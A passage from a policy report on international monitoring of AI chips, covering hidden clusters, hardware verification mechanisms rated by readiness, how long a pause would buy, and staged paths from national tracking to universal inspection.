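Twenty sites of 1,000 chips each would have the same total speed as the single large one, before any losses from slow connections. But splitting the chips up gives monitors more chances to catch the violator, because they need to find only one site to start an investigation. If each site has a 5% chance of discovery per year, independently of the others, the chance that monitors find at least one in a year is 64%. If each has a 1% chance, it is 18%. Nobody knows the actual chance of discovery for each site.

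Moving the 20,000 chips to a third country may make them easier to find. The host government has less reason to keep a foreign government's secret, and it can enter the building under its own law. Under the rule of November 2026, an American supplier would also have to ask about the site's customers. The reciprocal treaty is weakest in this case, because the chips may not violate it unless it covers chips that each side's companies own or rent abroad.

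A state outside the agreement hasn't promised to declare anything, so it can build the cluster openly, which makes the cluster easier to find but harder to stop. Scher and colleagues cite three precedents for using force against such states: the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. But Iran and Iraq had both joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so these cases are weak evidence of how a state that never signed would respond. The members' promise not to retaliate wouldn't bind such a state.

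### Which hardware suits which setting

Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. He rates how ready each is, from usable today to speculative, and how well it fits four settings. His bilateral setting combines export controls with mutual checks, so it covers both the supplier-led and reciprocal levels in this report.

| Setting | Mechanisms that fit best | Readiness |
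|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Cloud companies' usage records, customer identity checks, software that recognizes training, licenses | Mostly usable now or soon |
| Bilateral agreement | Export controls, controls on chipmaking equipment, location tracking, remote attestation, remote disabling | Export controls work now, location tracking could soon, and disabling needs research |
| Multilateral treaty | Physical inspection, supply chain controls, meters on chips, proof of training, tamper-resistant processors beside chips, off-switches | Inspection and some supply chain controls work now, and the rest need research |
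| Industry self-regulation | Usage records, refusal of cloud access, a company's own licensing rules | Mostly usable now |

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature. Even a tool that is ready for domestic use may not be ready for a treaty between rivals, where the parties worry most about deception. For example, software that reads a cluster's power use and network traffic has recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But the operators in that result weren't trying to deceive it, and nobody has systematically tested it against operators who were.

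His finding is less discouraging for an agreement that covers only location, because most of the immature mechanisms check how chips are used. In proof of training, for example, a developer saves snapshots of a model as it learns so that an inspector can replay parts of the run. New hardware would do little about the violation in this section, since a meter introduced in 2030 wouldn't be inside the 20,000 hidden chips.

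The ratings are also Ansari's own reading of the published literature. He didn't survey engineers, and he notes that chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further along than their publications show.

Timing is a bigger problem for agreements that do need new hardware. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms and another four years to deploy them widely. If work started at the end of 2026, the mechanisms would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. He thinks chip production may stay concentrated enough to impose such hardware until about 2032 (pessimistically) or 2036 (optimistically). On the pessimistic view, even the fastest program would finish slightly too late.

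### How much time a pause would buy

Some governments may want to pause AI development while they build a monitoring system. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause would gain about six months if the United States paused alone, and a couple of years if China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere.

The only source they cite for this is a page of trends by country, consulted in October 2025, from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models. Such a comparison can show how far behind each country was then. Using that lag to estimate how much time a halt would gain assumes that the followers would keep up their pace after the leaders stopped. The followers might slow down without new leading models to learn from, or speed up if researchers and investors moved to them. The estimate for the rest of the world is even less certain, because developers there would need chips that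 the two powers could try to withhold.

Both figures measure how long others would need to reach the leaders' current position. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long anyone would then take to reach superintelligence. The figures are best used as rough guesses about how long a pause could last before participating countries had to extend it to others or give it up.

A government could prepare a registry and train inspectors in six months, but the more optimistic estimates for systems that check chip use are one to three years. A couple of years might be enough for a first version if work began at once. An American pause would make most sense as an opening offer to China, because it could not by itself protect the world for long enough to finish the technology.

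### Moving from one level to the next

Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario with six stages, which they don't recommend as a plan. The first four stages concern monitoring. In the last two, the world works on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and then builds it safely.

| Stage | What governments do about chips | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| One | Track chips at home, make limited declarations and begin research on verification | National-only |
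| Two | The United States and China confidentially exchange data center locations and capacities each year and announce large training runs | National-only, with declarations to a rival |
| Three | Negotiate limits and consolidation, and test ways to check chip use | Reciprocal inspection, as a trial |
| Four | Put the full agreement into force | Universal inspection |

The path also includes steps unrelated to counting chips. In the first stage, for example, the American and Chinese leaders promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. The second stage calls for secure channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials, similar to the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026.

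Supplier-led and bloc monitoring have no stage of their own, but both could make the later stages easier. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part in an agreement. Scher and colleagues list keeping advanced chips and their supply chains in a small group of countries as one of the measures that could begin today. They also want the US government to work with China on common standards, but China may see little reason to cooperate while that government is trying to keep it out of the group.

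Ansari proposes starting with domestic regulation, then adding bilateral enforcement and finally a multilateral treaty, and says nuclear governance developed in a similar way. The dates don't fit that sequence very well, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, two years before the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, their first agreement to limit long-range missiles. Governments don't have to finish one level before starting the next, and many states could agree on a registry while the two largest powers were still arguing about inspectors.

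Governments can start now to track chips, look for unannounced data centers and run trial inspections with satellite images. They can also disclose the locations of their biggest sites to other countries with large AI industries. Before an agreement takes effect, Scher and colleagues want national authorities to monitor clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, and companies to install cameras and limits on network speed, so that inspectors only have to check the equipment. They also advise governments not to build covert data centers, which costs nothing and would prevent the violation at the start of this section.

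Before reciprocal inspection can start, it needs trained inspectors, common rules for counting chips and a secure way to exchange lists. Universal inspection also needs production tracking and enough space in monitored buildings for the chips that have to move. For agreements that limit training, Scher and Thiergart would start work early on secure processors to sit beside existing chips, data centers that both sides trust, and chips that can run finished models but not train new ones. They would also start protecting AI models against theft, since a thief who copies a finished model doesn't need to train it.

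Some steps are harder to reverse than others. A government can end talks or repeal a reporting law quickly. It can't take back the locations of its data centers after sharing them with a rival, so the exchange of locations in the second stage is a bigger commitment than it looks. Consolidation would take months to undo, and destroyed chips can't be recovered. Scher and colleagues also mention ways to make leaving deliberately difficult. Chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working, or important data centers could move to third countries that would seize them if their owner withdrew. Such measures reassure the other parties because they are hard to reverse, which is also a good reason to test the inspections first.

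The effects of delay can also be hard to reverse. Every chip sold without a record adds to the stock that monitors will later have to search for. Scher and colleagues think large secret government clusters probably don't exist yet, but that governments may build them once they see more strategic value in AI. And if someone trains a dangerous model before an agreement begins, limits on training won't be enough, because anyone with a copy can run it. Monitors would then also have to check how chips are used to run existing models, which requires more intrusive methods.

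### The lowest level for each goal

The table gives the lowest level that could serve each goal, though a higher level might work better. It assumes that the violator may be a government, except in the row on smuggling, where most violators are companies and criminals.

| Goal | Lowest level that could serve it | Why less isn't enough | What success still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing others the very largest sites | National-only, with published addresses | Without a list, others can't tell which large sites the state admits to | Good satellite images, and no serious attempt at concealment |
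| Stopping smuggling | Supplier-led | An importing country can't follow chips across its borders | Checks based on sales records, and similar terms from other suppliers |
| Recording most new chips at the factory | Bloc | No single country controls every production step | Cooperation from Taiwan above all, and some estimate of Chinese production |
| Reassuring a rival | Reciprocal inspection | A bloc's inspectors all come from one side | Challenge inspections, and a limit high enough that small hidden sites don't matter |
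| Capping training worldwide | Universal inspection | Two states can't bind the rest | Checks on how chips are used, few hidden chips, and governments willing to act against a violator |
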